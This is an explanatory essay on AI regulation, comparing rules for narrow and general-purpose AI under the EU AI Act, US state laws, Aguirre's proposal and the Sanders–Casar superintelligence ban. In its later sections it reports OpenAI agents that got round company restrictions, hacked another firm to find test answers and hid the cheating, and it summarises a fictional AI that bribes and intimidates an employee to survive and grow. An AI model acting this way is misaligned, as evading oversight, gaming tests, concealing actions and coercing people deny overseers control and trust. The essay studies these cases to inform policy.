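# Regulating Weak and Strong AI: Separate Legal Regimes and the Governance of Research on General AI

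## Narrow, general and strong AI, and the points at which law can act

The debate over regulating weak and strong AI is about whether lawmakers should treat weak AI, which is built for one task, differently from strong AI, which can do most of what a human mind can do. It is also about whether they should govern research on the more general systems before anyone has a product to sell.

American states considered more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). State AI laws differ greatly in purpose. Two of the best known are Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which addresses bias in automated decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which addresses catastrophes that the most capable models might cause. Roughly speaking,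 Colorado regulates a use of AI and California regulates a kind of model, and much of the argument over weak and strong AI is about which of these legislatures should regulate.

### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Narrow AI, or weak AI, does one task or a small set of tasks. Two examples from Google DeepMind are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. "Weak" is a poor word for either of them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" on a scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, which rates performance and breadth separately. This means that AlphaGo plays at least as well as the top one per cent of skilled adults but can do nothing else.

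General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that has at least as wide a range of mental skills as a well-educated adult and is at least as good at them. Such a system might draft a contract, repair a database, and then learn bookkeeping by asking an accountant questions. The usual definition includes learning new skills and knowing when to ask questions but, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), does not require a robot body.

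Hendrycks and colleagues follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining superintelligence as an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. Such a system would outdo the best physicists at physics and the best negotiators at negotiation. Other writers include more than ability in their definitions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, Glenn (2023) defines superintelligence as a general AI so advanced that it sets its own goals, without human awareness or understanding.

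These categories are regions on a scale, and systems can fall between them. They are also a limited guide for lawmakers to how dangerous a system is. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after general AI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can run a sophisticated cyber campaign against a power grid. Neither would need the breadth of general AI. A law that singles out general AI because it is dangerous therefore uses breadth as a proxy for danger, and it could miss dangerous narrow systems or cover general systems that pose little danger.

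### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The phrase "strong AI" comes from the philosopher John Searle, for whom it meant something quite different than it usually does today. His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) distinguished weak AI, the claim that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, from strong AI, the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", with real understanding and other mental states.

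Searle thought strong AI in this sense was false, and argued against it with the Chinese Room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the shapes against his rulebook and passes back other shapes. These form such excellent answers that the people outside cannot tell him from a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what the man does, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

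The most common reply is that the man is part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Some critics responded that the man's head might then contain a second mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* covers decades of further replies, and philosophers have not settled the dispute.

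Later writers used "strong AI" for general ability. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used it to mean an AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel preferred "artificial general intelligence" partly to avoid confusion with Searle's use of "strong AI", according to Proulx's (2007) summary of Goertzel's argument. Mark Gubrud used the newer term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, unaware of that paper, suggested it to Goertzel as a book title in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*).

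The confusion did not go away. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of strong AI and related terms. One requires a strong AI to be conscious, while OpenAI's instead describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

For a lawyer, the two senses raise different problems. If a machine has a mind, somebody must decide whether it can hold rights, own property or suffer a wrong, which are questions of legal personality. Glenn lists whether AGI should have rights, and which ones, among the open questions. With a machine that has general ability, the problem is the harm it could do to people or help people do to each other.

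The second problem does not depend on the first. Suppose someone passes a note into the Chinese Room asking how to break into a hospital's computers. If the rulebook is good enough, the answer will work whether or not anything in the room understands it. Burnell and colleagues similarly measure a system by what it can accomplish, regardless of how it does so. The disputes that follow are about what AI systems can do and what harm they could cause, so "strong AI" from here on means general AI.

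### General-purpose AI in law

"General-purpose AI model" sounds like "general AI" but means something different. The AI Act, the European Union's main AI statute, uses the term for models that can perform many distinct tasks. The models do not need human-level ability at those tasks.

In February 2023, while the EU was still drafting the AI Act, Glenn warned readers not to confuse AGI with "general purpose AI". A 2021 draft from the Council of the EU described general purpose AI through functions such as recognising images and speech, answering questions and translating. His example of the grey area was Gato, a DeepMind network that could perform 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm, but could not run an office.

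A model can therefore be general-purpose and mediocre. A true general AI would almost certainly fall within the legal category, but so do many lesser systems, and a regulator can apply the category without first deciding whether anyone has built AGI. The Act places extra duties on the most capable of these models because it considers them to carry systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk.

### From research to harm

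A company might set out to build a general-purpose model that a recruitment firm uses some years later to sort job applications.

At the research stage, engineers try out new methods on small models, and nobody outside the lab is affected yet. Lawmakers could require a review board to approve certain experiments first, as hospitals do with experiments on patients, or could forbid some lines of work altogether. They could also write a research exemption, which leaves research and testing before market release outside the law.

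**Training** is the stage at which the company runs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre to produce the full model. This stage is unusually easy to monitor. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that officials can count chips and measure their output, that some of the data centres are visible by satellite, and that a single firm, ASML of the Netherlands, supplies all of the most advanced machines for printing such chips. A government can require a notice or a licence once training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, passes a threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. The drawback is that a limit on chips restricts medical research as well as weapons research.

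**Internal use.** After a model is trained, the company's own staff use it before any customer does. They use it to write code and perhaps to run experiments for its successor. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system "Recursive AI" if it could carry out the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input, producing markedly better AI. If that happens, it will happen at this stage, when there are no consumers yet for consumer protection law to protect. Curl and Rozenshtein sort the points of intervention by actor into seven stages, from chip makers to end users, with no separate stage for internal use.

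A company can release a model by selling access over the internet or by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Legislatures can require developers to run safety tests before release and to report publicly on how they ran them. The method of release has legal consequences because a company can cut off a customer's access but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

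Law can act on a particular use of AI, such as the recruitment firm's screening tool. Use-based regulation covers hiring whatever the technology behind it. Illinois has a law against discriminatory AI in hiring, and a rule of that type can bind an old-fashioned résumé sorter as well as a tool built on the newest model. The firm knows far more than the model's developer about how the tool works in practice. But somebody has to monitor thousands of such uses, and Curl and Rozenshtein doubt that the people closest to them always have the means or the incentive to do it.

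**Liability.** If the hiring tool rejects an applicant because of her race and she sues, a judge must decide whether the developer, the recruitment firm or the employer pays. A common principle in accident law puts the cost on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, but that party is often hard to identify when several companies are involved.

### Rules before harm and liability after it

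Every step in that story before the lawsuit calls for an ex ante rule, a duty that applies before harm occurs. Liability applies afterwards, but the prospect of paying damages also makes companies more careful beforehand.

Ex ante rules and liability each have a weakness that the other partly covers. An ex ante rule requires lawmakers to predict what will go wrong, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses, and a bad prediction burdens people who would have done no harm. Liability lets courts learn from real cases, but only after people have been harmed. Curl and Rozenshtein favour prevention where harm is fast or hard to undo. They add that liability is weaker when the harm exceeds what the defendant can pay. A company worth ten billion dollars has no more to lose from a trillion-dollar disaster than from a ten-billion-dollar one. Compulsory insurance or an industry fund can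 cover some of the shortfall, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear accidents in the United States.

How one weighs these points depends heavily on what one expects general AI to do. There is good reason to rely on the courts if one expects ordinary accidents spread out over time, but not if one fears a single irreversible catastrophe, after which there might be no one left to sue or no court able to repair the damage.

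Any regulatory regime needs a scope, duties, a regulator to enforce them, and penalties. SB 53 has a simple version of each. It covers developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, and requires them to report safety incidents and follow their own published safety frameworks. California's Attorney General can sue those who fail to comply, for up to $1,000,000. That is a small sum for a large AI company, but research on deterrence suggests that the likelihood of getting caught matters much more than the size of the penalty. A regulator that cannot see what happens inside a laboratory will therefore struggle to deter violations, even with large penalties.

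### AI in December 2026, and four positions

As of December 2026, a single AI model can do work that would once have required many separate programs, or a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, researches a topic and drafts the summary, analyses scientific data, and builds a website and then checks that it works. After its release in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported objections from Australian specialists. Newer models have followed. Whether the best of them count as general AI depends on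 the definition, but they are far broader than anything the older literature considered. Glenn wrote in 2023 that AGI did not exist and that each application of AI at the time had a single purpose. Arguments that rest on that description need to be rechecked against current models.

There are four competing positions on what the law should do. One is to set separate duties for narrow AI and general-purpose models, each fitted to its own risks. Another is to ban superintelligence but allow narrow AI. Supporters of research oversight would intervene earlier, through licences or review boards for work that could lead to general AI. Their opponents want no special regime for strong AI and would rely on liability and rules based on how a system is used, whatever it can do.

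## The case for separate rules for narrow and general-purpose AI

In 2025, legislators in New Mexico introduced a bill, HB 60, that defined AI as technology that can "generate outputs, including content, decisions, predictions, or recommendations". It required disclosure of who owned the datasets behind a system and which factors in the data the system used to produce its outputs. A lender could quickly list the factors for a scoring model that uses income, debts and repayment history, but nobody could write a useful list for a chatbot that learned from trillions of words.

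New York's bill A6453-B had the opposite problem. It defined AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, although its provisions on the theft of model weights were clearly about generative models. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) use both bills to show the problems with applying one definition to two technologies, and give four reasons to treat the technologies differently.

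Narrow and general-purpose AI systems differ first in how they are trained. To build a narrow system, a developer collects examples with known answers, such as past loans and whether the borrower repaid, and trains a model to predict the answer for new cases. A general-purpose language model learns to fill in missing words across an enormous body of text. It has no particular task until someone gives it one through written instructions or fine-tuning, which means a little further training on a smaller set of examples. Wang and colleagues still classify a fine-tuned model as general-purpose. The argument for separate rules holds whether or not anyone has built general AI.

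### Why the older tools stop working

Before ChatGPT, regulators mostly dealt with software that helped decide things about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat. These uses raised much the same worries, so one set of rules could cover them all. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights set out common expectations of notice, explanation and protection from biased algorithms, whatever the field. Such rules cover much less of what can go wrong with a model that also writes children's stories, drafts contracts and debugs code. It may write stories that don't suit a six-year-old, invent contract clauses, leak client files or leave security holes in code.

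A rule for the model as a whole would have to ignore everything that makes each of these uses risky. It could still be based on the model's size and the computing power used to train it, which are easy to measure but predict harm poorly. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Their example of a versatile model is GPT-4, from 2023, and current models do many more kinds of work, which strengthens the point.

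They would rather have regulators target uses and consequences, partly because companies can engineer their way around a technical definition. European law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations instead. This produced commercially useful new crops that fell outside the rules but may have posed equal or greater risks.

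**Audits** are also harder to carry out on general-purpose models. An auditor can test a narrow hiring model on applications that the developer kept out of the training data and for which the right answer is known. It is clear what to test, the test covers the kinds of inputs the model will receive in use, and a second auditor can repeat it. With a general-purpose model, the auditor must rely on benchmarks of broad abilities such as reasoning. These often consist of multiple-choice questions and may have little to do with what customers use the model for. The model's behaviour also changes with the instructions and fine-tuning that each customer adds.

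Wang and colleagues criticise California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or enable critical harm. In their view, testing the model alone leaves out the users, software and organisations that determine whether harm occurs. They want the model and its application scrutinised together, and do not offer a better test of the model itself.

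This objection is much stronger for some tests than for others. Testing a chatbot before an employer has set it up reveals little about whether it will discriminate against older applicants, because that depends heavily on the setup. Whether a model can explain how to culture a dangerous virus is a narrower and clearer question. A developer can miss this ability by prompting the model poorly, but a positive result is informative whoever the eventual customer is.

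General-purpose models also raise legal problems that narrow ones mostly did not. Their output can copy a novel, libel a politician, imitate a grandmother's voice on the telephone or help someone design a chemical weapon, while a model that scores loans does none of these things. These problems belong to separate bodies of law, each with its own experts and attitude to risk. Copyright lawyers argue over authorship and fair use, while officials who deal with biological and nuclear weapons control materials before anything has gone wrong. The people running a single AI statute would lack much of the expertise it needs if their experience were in discrimination and consumer protection.

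Wang and colleagues propose studying the "risk chain", all the steps from a bad intention to an actual harm. A would-be bioterrorist has to find an idea, turn it into genetic data, turn the data into a living organism, then grow, test and release it. Regulators should identify what makes each step difficult, work out which existing laws rely on that difficulty, and ask whether AI removes it. A model can shorten the reading and planning, and it may suggest ingredients that no one controls. But it cannot supply a laboratory, so screening orders for biological materials and licensing researchers remain useful. Deleting key methods from published papers would be less effective, because it relies on the knowledge being hard to get.

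Finally, narrow and general-purpose AI tend to have different supply chains. The developer of a narrow tool usually knows what it is for and often builds it with the customer. Courts can then ask whether the developer should have foreseen the harm, which is a basic condition of liability in most cases. The developer of a general-purpose model may never hear of the company that fine-tunes it, the one that builds it into an app, or the clinic that buys the app. Courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone, and a model developer can argue that it should be treated the same way.

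Under American product liability law, a supplier of parts is generally liable only if the part itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial role in fitting it into the product. That works for a brake pad, which installation doesn't change, but fine-tuning changes the model itself, and a court may need long and costly expert evidence to establish whose change caused the harm. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that the original developers should escape responsibility, because there are few of them, they control access to their models, and everyone downstream depends on them.

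These arguments support treating the two kinds of AI differently, but not an extensive code for general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues would mostly regulate uses, and would allow rules based on a model's technical properties only as a last resort. They would require that the risk be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, that rules on conduct be impractical, and that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They think catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, may qualify.

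### Three layers of duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a model and a system, which is the product that someone builds with a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on a GPT model. The Act regulates systems mainly by their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

The rules on uses came first. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses, such as scoring exams, deciding who gets credit and sorting CVs, are legal but subject to heavy duties. Transparency duties apply to chatbots and image generators, and few or no duties apply to most other systems.

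A second layer covers all general-purpose models, whatever anyone uses them for. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the consolidated text of the provision, sets out the provider's main duties. ("Provider" is the Act's word for the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market.) It must:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the authorities on request;
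- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The two documentation duties do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless the models pose systemic risk. The third layer covers models with systemic risk, which the Act identifies partly by training compute. Their providers must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and keep them secure against attack, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

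The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained neither of the model layers. It sorted AI by the risk of its use, so it had no obvious place for a product without a particular use. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models while amending the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. ChatGPT's arrival in November 2022 had made the subject urgent. The final negotiations in December 2023 produced the split between light duties for all models and heavier ones for the most capable.

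Most of the duties in the second layer require passing on information, so they address the supply-chain problem fairly directly. An app developer cannot assess a hiring product without knowing something about the model inside it. The required evaluations of systemic-risk models are harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' doubts about testing models in isolation, although such evaluations are easiest to defend when they test for specific dangerous abilities.

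### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's dates and added a ban.

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the eight original banned practices | Providers and users of AI systems | February 2025 |
| Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
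| Evaluation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot; mark AI-generated content | Mainly providers of those systems | 2 August 2026; for marking by generators already on sale, 2 December 2026 |
| No AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Providers and users of AI systems | 2 December 2026 |
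| Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Providers and users of those systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Providers and users of those systems | 2 August 2028 |

The part of the Act that lawmakers originally designed for narrow AI will therefore be the last to apply. The main reason for the delay is a lack of technical standards telling companies how to comply. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published a single standard, on quality management. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, and points their providers to a code of practice instead. Europe has found it hard to agree on how to test narrow systems, though they may be easier to test than general-purpose ones, as Wang and colleagues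 argue.

Some high-risk systems will be exempt from the rules even after December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, a system already on the market by then will come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Selling one copy by that date is enough, because the exemption covers later copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

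The new ban on sexual images shows how one law can treat narrow and general-purpose AI differently. A narrow tool, such as an app built to undress people in photographs, is illegal because of its purpose. A general image generator can cause the same harm but has no such purpose, so its legality depends on whether it can foreseeably and repeatably produce the images and whether its provider has put reasonable safeguards in place.

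### One hiring decision, two tools

Suppose a private retailer in the EU has 4,000 applications for fifty jobs and wants software to rank them. It could buy a tool that only ranks applications, trained by a small software firm on past ones.

This is a narrow system in a high-risk use. Its model is not general-purpose, so the software firm has no duties under the second and third layers. From December 2027 the firm, as provider, must manage the tool's risks, use training data that meets quality criteria, document how the tool works and check that it conforms to the Act before selling it. The retailer, as a "deployer" (the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system), must follow the firm's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

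These duties could still apply if a manager makes the final decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a tool may count as high-risk if it materially influences the decision. As of December 2026, however, none of the high-risk duties apply yet, so the rejected applicant has to rely on older law, such as the rules on discrimination and personal data.

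The retailer's recruiters could instead paste the applications into a general chatbot and ask for a ranking. The company behind the chatbot must already document its model, have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also evaluate and secure it and report serious incidents. None of these duties is about hiring, and a company could meet them all with a chatbot that ranks women below equally qualified men.

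Who will owe the hiring duties in December 2027 depends heavily on how the chatbot company markets its product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a chatbot as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. The chatbot company would then be the provider of a high-risk system, with the same duties as the small software firm, and the retailer would still be a deployer. Terms of service that forbid using the chatbot for hiring would not change this if the company's advertisements show a recruiter using it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers name recruitment as a use of their products.

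If all the company's materials clearly rule out use in hiring, the retailer would become the provider instead. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 25*, on responsibility along the supply chain, gives that role to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The retailer's personnel department would have to produce the technical documentation and conformity assessment for a chatbot that it did not build and cannot inspect.

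Perhaps more often, the retailer will buy a recruitment app that another firm has built on the chatbot's model. The app firm is then the provider of the high-risk system, the retailer is the deployer, and the model's developer must supply the app firm with information. This is probably the best of the chatbot cases for the applicant, because the hiring duties fall on a company that chose to sell hiring software.

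### General models inside narrow products

The recruitment app is also the basis of the main objection to separate regimes. It looks like a narrow product but contains a general model, so the two companies involved could each hold the other responsible, the model's developer because it never chose to enter the hiring business and the app firm because it never trained the model.

This would be a serious flaw if a product had to belong to only one regime, but in the EU both sets of duties apply: the app must meet the hiring rules, and the model inside it must meet the model rules. A single regime would still have to divide responsibility between the same two companies.

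The 2026 amendments strengthened the links between them. When responsibility for a system passes to a new provider, the original one must now hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs. Supervision is also simpler when one company or corporate group develops both the model and the system, because in most such cases the European Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for supervising both. National authorities still supervise outside customers such as the retailer.

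The rules still have gaps. The original provider does not have to cooperate with a new one if it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. This is reasonable for a company that does not want its system used for hiring, but the retailer in the example could take on a provider's duties just when it loses the right to the information it needs to fulfil them. The rule on written agreements might help, but a company that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign one. Lawmakers could require such a company to also take reasonable technical steps against the use, as they have done for sexual images.

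The boundaries are also uncertain. Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, but CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) observes that this can be hard to discern for general-purpose systems and for agentic ones, which carry out tasks by themselves. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft and will not bind the courts. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not address who must comply when one company fine-tunes another's model.

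These problems require better drafting, but they do not undermine the main reason for two sets of duties, which is that the app firm and the model's developer know and control different things. The app firm can test whether the product treats applicants fairly, but only the developer can describe how it trained the model or fix a weakness that affects every product built on the model.

### Letting general AI act only with consent

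A more radical division would depend on what each kind of AI may do without permission. It appears in one of the fictional stories in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), in each of which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. In this story, companies begin to sell general AI in late 2026, and a nervous public develops a strong social taboo.

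Under the taboo, narrow systems may act on the public by themselves, for example by driving cars on public roads or posting films on social media. A general system may suggest an action to a human, who approves it and takes responsibility, or it may act freely in a closed setting where everyone affected has agreed in advance. It may not operate a robot in the street or post online without a human in the loop.

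Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave solutions out of their paper and do not recommend this arrangement. It is still attractive as a rule because a regulator would not need to predict everything a general system might do. Someone would have to agree to each effect or answer for it. The EU's existing duties on general-purpose models are mostly about paperwork and testing, and include no such requirement.

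The rule would be awkward in practice. In the hiring example, the narrow ranking tool could reject an applicant with no human involved, while the chatbot would need either the applicant's consent or a recruiter's approval, even though the applicant suffers the same loss in both cases. Consent would not mean much from someone who needs the job, and a recruiter with 4,000 applications would soon approve whatever the chatbot suggested. The EU's draft approach is more demanding, since a human's approval does not by itself take a hiring tool out of the high-risk class. The rule would also be far more disruptive now than when the story appeared in 2025, because general-purpose models already fill in online forms and update customer records, usually without the consent of the people affected.

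In the story, the arrangement breaks down. Companies pass off general systems as narrow ones, which is possible because the dividing line is "always a judgement call". They also build special facilities where general AI runs whole businesses, and employ people to carry out its instructions. These people are legally in charge but now just approve what the AI decides.

The final failure comes from a narrow system that a social media company uses to make entertaining posts. Because it was trained to imitate people, the system has picked up something like a wish to survive. It sends a robot to bribe and intimidate an employee of a general AI company, obtains a copy of that company's system, and uses it to become general itself. The weakness this exposes is realistic, even though the chain of events is far-fetched. Narrow systems were left free under the taboo because they were assumed to have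 no goals of their own and to stay narrow, and nobody was checking whether either assumption held.

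## The case for banning superintelligence and leaving narrow AI free

The taboo in Critch and Tsimerman's story let companies build general AI of any strength, as long as it acted only with someone's consent. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think this rule applies too late, because a system that far exceeds human ability could, once built, trick or pressure the people whose consent it needs. They would therefore forbid anyone to build one.

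Supporters of a ban start from the principle that nobody should build a machine that people cannot control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who sponsor an American bill to ban superintelligence, argue that companies are already losing control of much weaker systems. Their main example became public in July 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that this happened during a safety exercise, and that the agents hacked another AI firm, Hugging Face, to find the answers to an assignment and then tried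 to hide their cheating.

This incident is good evidence that a leading company can lose track of its own agents. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the agents were looking for the answers to a test and better monitoring might have caught them on the first day. Supporters of a ban reply that OpenAI could recover from two weeks of inattention only because its agents were not capable of much worse, and that with a superintelligence there might be no chance to learn from the mistake.

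Supporters also argue that people can get most of what they want from AI without superintelligence. A hospital that wants to find tumours earlier needs a model that is very good at reading scans, not one that can also negotiate, write software or run a company. How much narrow tools can supply is an empirical question, but the argument requires only that the extra benefits of superintelligence are not worth the risk. Whether they are depends heavily on how large one thinks the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at one in ten should be willing to wait a long time for some cures, while someone who puts it at one in a billion may reasonably refuse to.

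### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. A short preamble welcomes AI tools as a possible source of health and prosperity. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, as well as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

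The scientific condition puts the burden of proof on developers, much as drug licensing requires a manufacturer to show that a drug is safe before selling it. The condition about the public would still apply if the science were settled. Even if researchers agreed that a superintelligence would obey its owners perfectly, voters might reject it because they expected to lose their jobs or did not trust the owners.

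The statement does not specify how to judge whether either condition has been met. It names no body to decide when scientists agree, and it leaves open whether public support would be shown by a referendum, an opinion poll or an act of parliament. Scientists would also struggle to reach a consensus about a system that nobody may build. Drug trials can start with small doses. The nearest equivalent for superintelligence would be to test control methods on weaker systems and see whether they still work as the systems become more capable. The conditions' vagueness does little harm in a petition, which is meant to show how many people share a view, but a legislature could not enact them as written.

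### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, had already published a more detailed plan in his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He uses AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence" and would restrict systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence.

Many useful systems have one or two of these properties. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. AlphaFold is superb at one task but doesn't act in the world. A simple chatbot can discuss almost anything, but it only responds to prompts and is often wrong. Aguirre thinks such systems can remain tools. A system with all three properties could replace the people who use it and might be able to resist them.

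He proposes hard limits on computing power of 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it. Below those limits, safety duties would become stricter as a system combined more of the three properties. Developers of systems with all three would also face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Narrower and more passive tools would face lighter rules.

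This is a better guide to loss of control than breadth alone, because a system that knows a great deal but never acts on its own is much easier to contain. Like breadth, it is a poor guide to misuse, so a narrow program that designs viruses would need separate rules.

The plan would also be more disruptive now than when Aguirre published it. In early 2025, most people used AI by asking a chatbot questions, and lawmakers could have kept general AI from becoming autonomous mainly by stopping companies from building certain products. As of December 2026, general-purpose models carry out many tasks by themselves. Lawmakers would have to either take some of that autonomy away from businesses that rely on it or accept the present level and forbid more.

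### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, first tried to slow AI in March 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), a bill that would halt construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. On 3 September he and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They introduced it on 23 September, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Press Releases* (2026).

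The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* that the ban would apply to a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The 2025 statement would let a prohibition end once its two conditions were met, but Congress would have to change the law to end the bill's ban.

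The pause would have a much larger immediate effect. It would apply to work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a hundredth of Aguirre's limit. By most outside estimates, GPT-4 had passed that level in 2023, so the pause would stop work on the successors to every leading model. The EU uses the same figure to help identify models with systemic risk, but it lets their developers keep working.

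Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Because the pause has no fixed end date, a Senate dispute over appointments or a refusal to fund the department could prolong it for years.

Afterwards, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The law would therefore apply before training and during internal use. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a cabinet-level department, advised by a board of experts, that would monitor the most capable systems throughout their life cycles. The department would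 supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists three of these: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes the last as a warning sign to watch for, which would be a much milder rule. Inspectors could use a list of warning signs to decide where to look, but a ban on every system with one of these characteristics could outlaw models already in use. The agents in the OpenAI incident, for example, tried to hide their actions from their supervisors. The main objection in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) is that the ban would cover existing models.

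An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves the company.

Most narrow AI would stay free because models that read scans or sort job applications usually take far fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, so their developers could continue without a charter. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of the "medical breakthroughs" that AI could bring. But the pause would apply even to a harmless narrow model if it were large enough. A small model built to design weapons would fall outside the pause, and only the rule on precursor characteristics might cover it.

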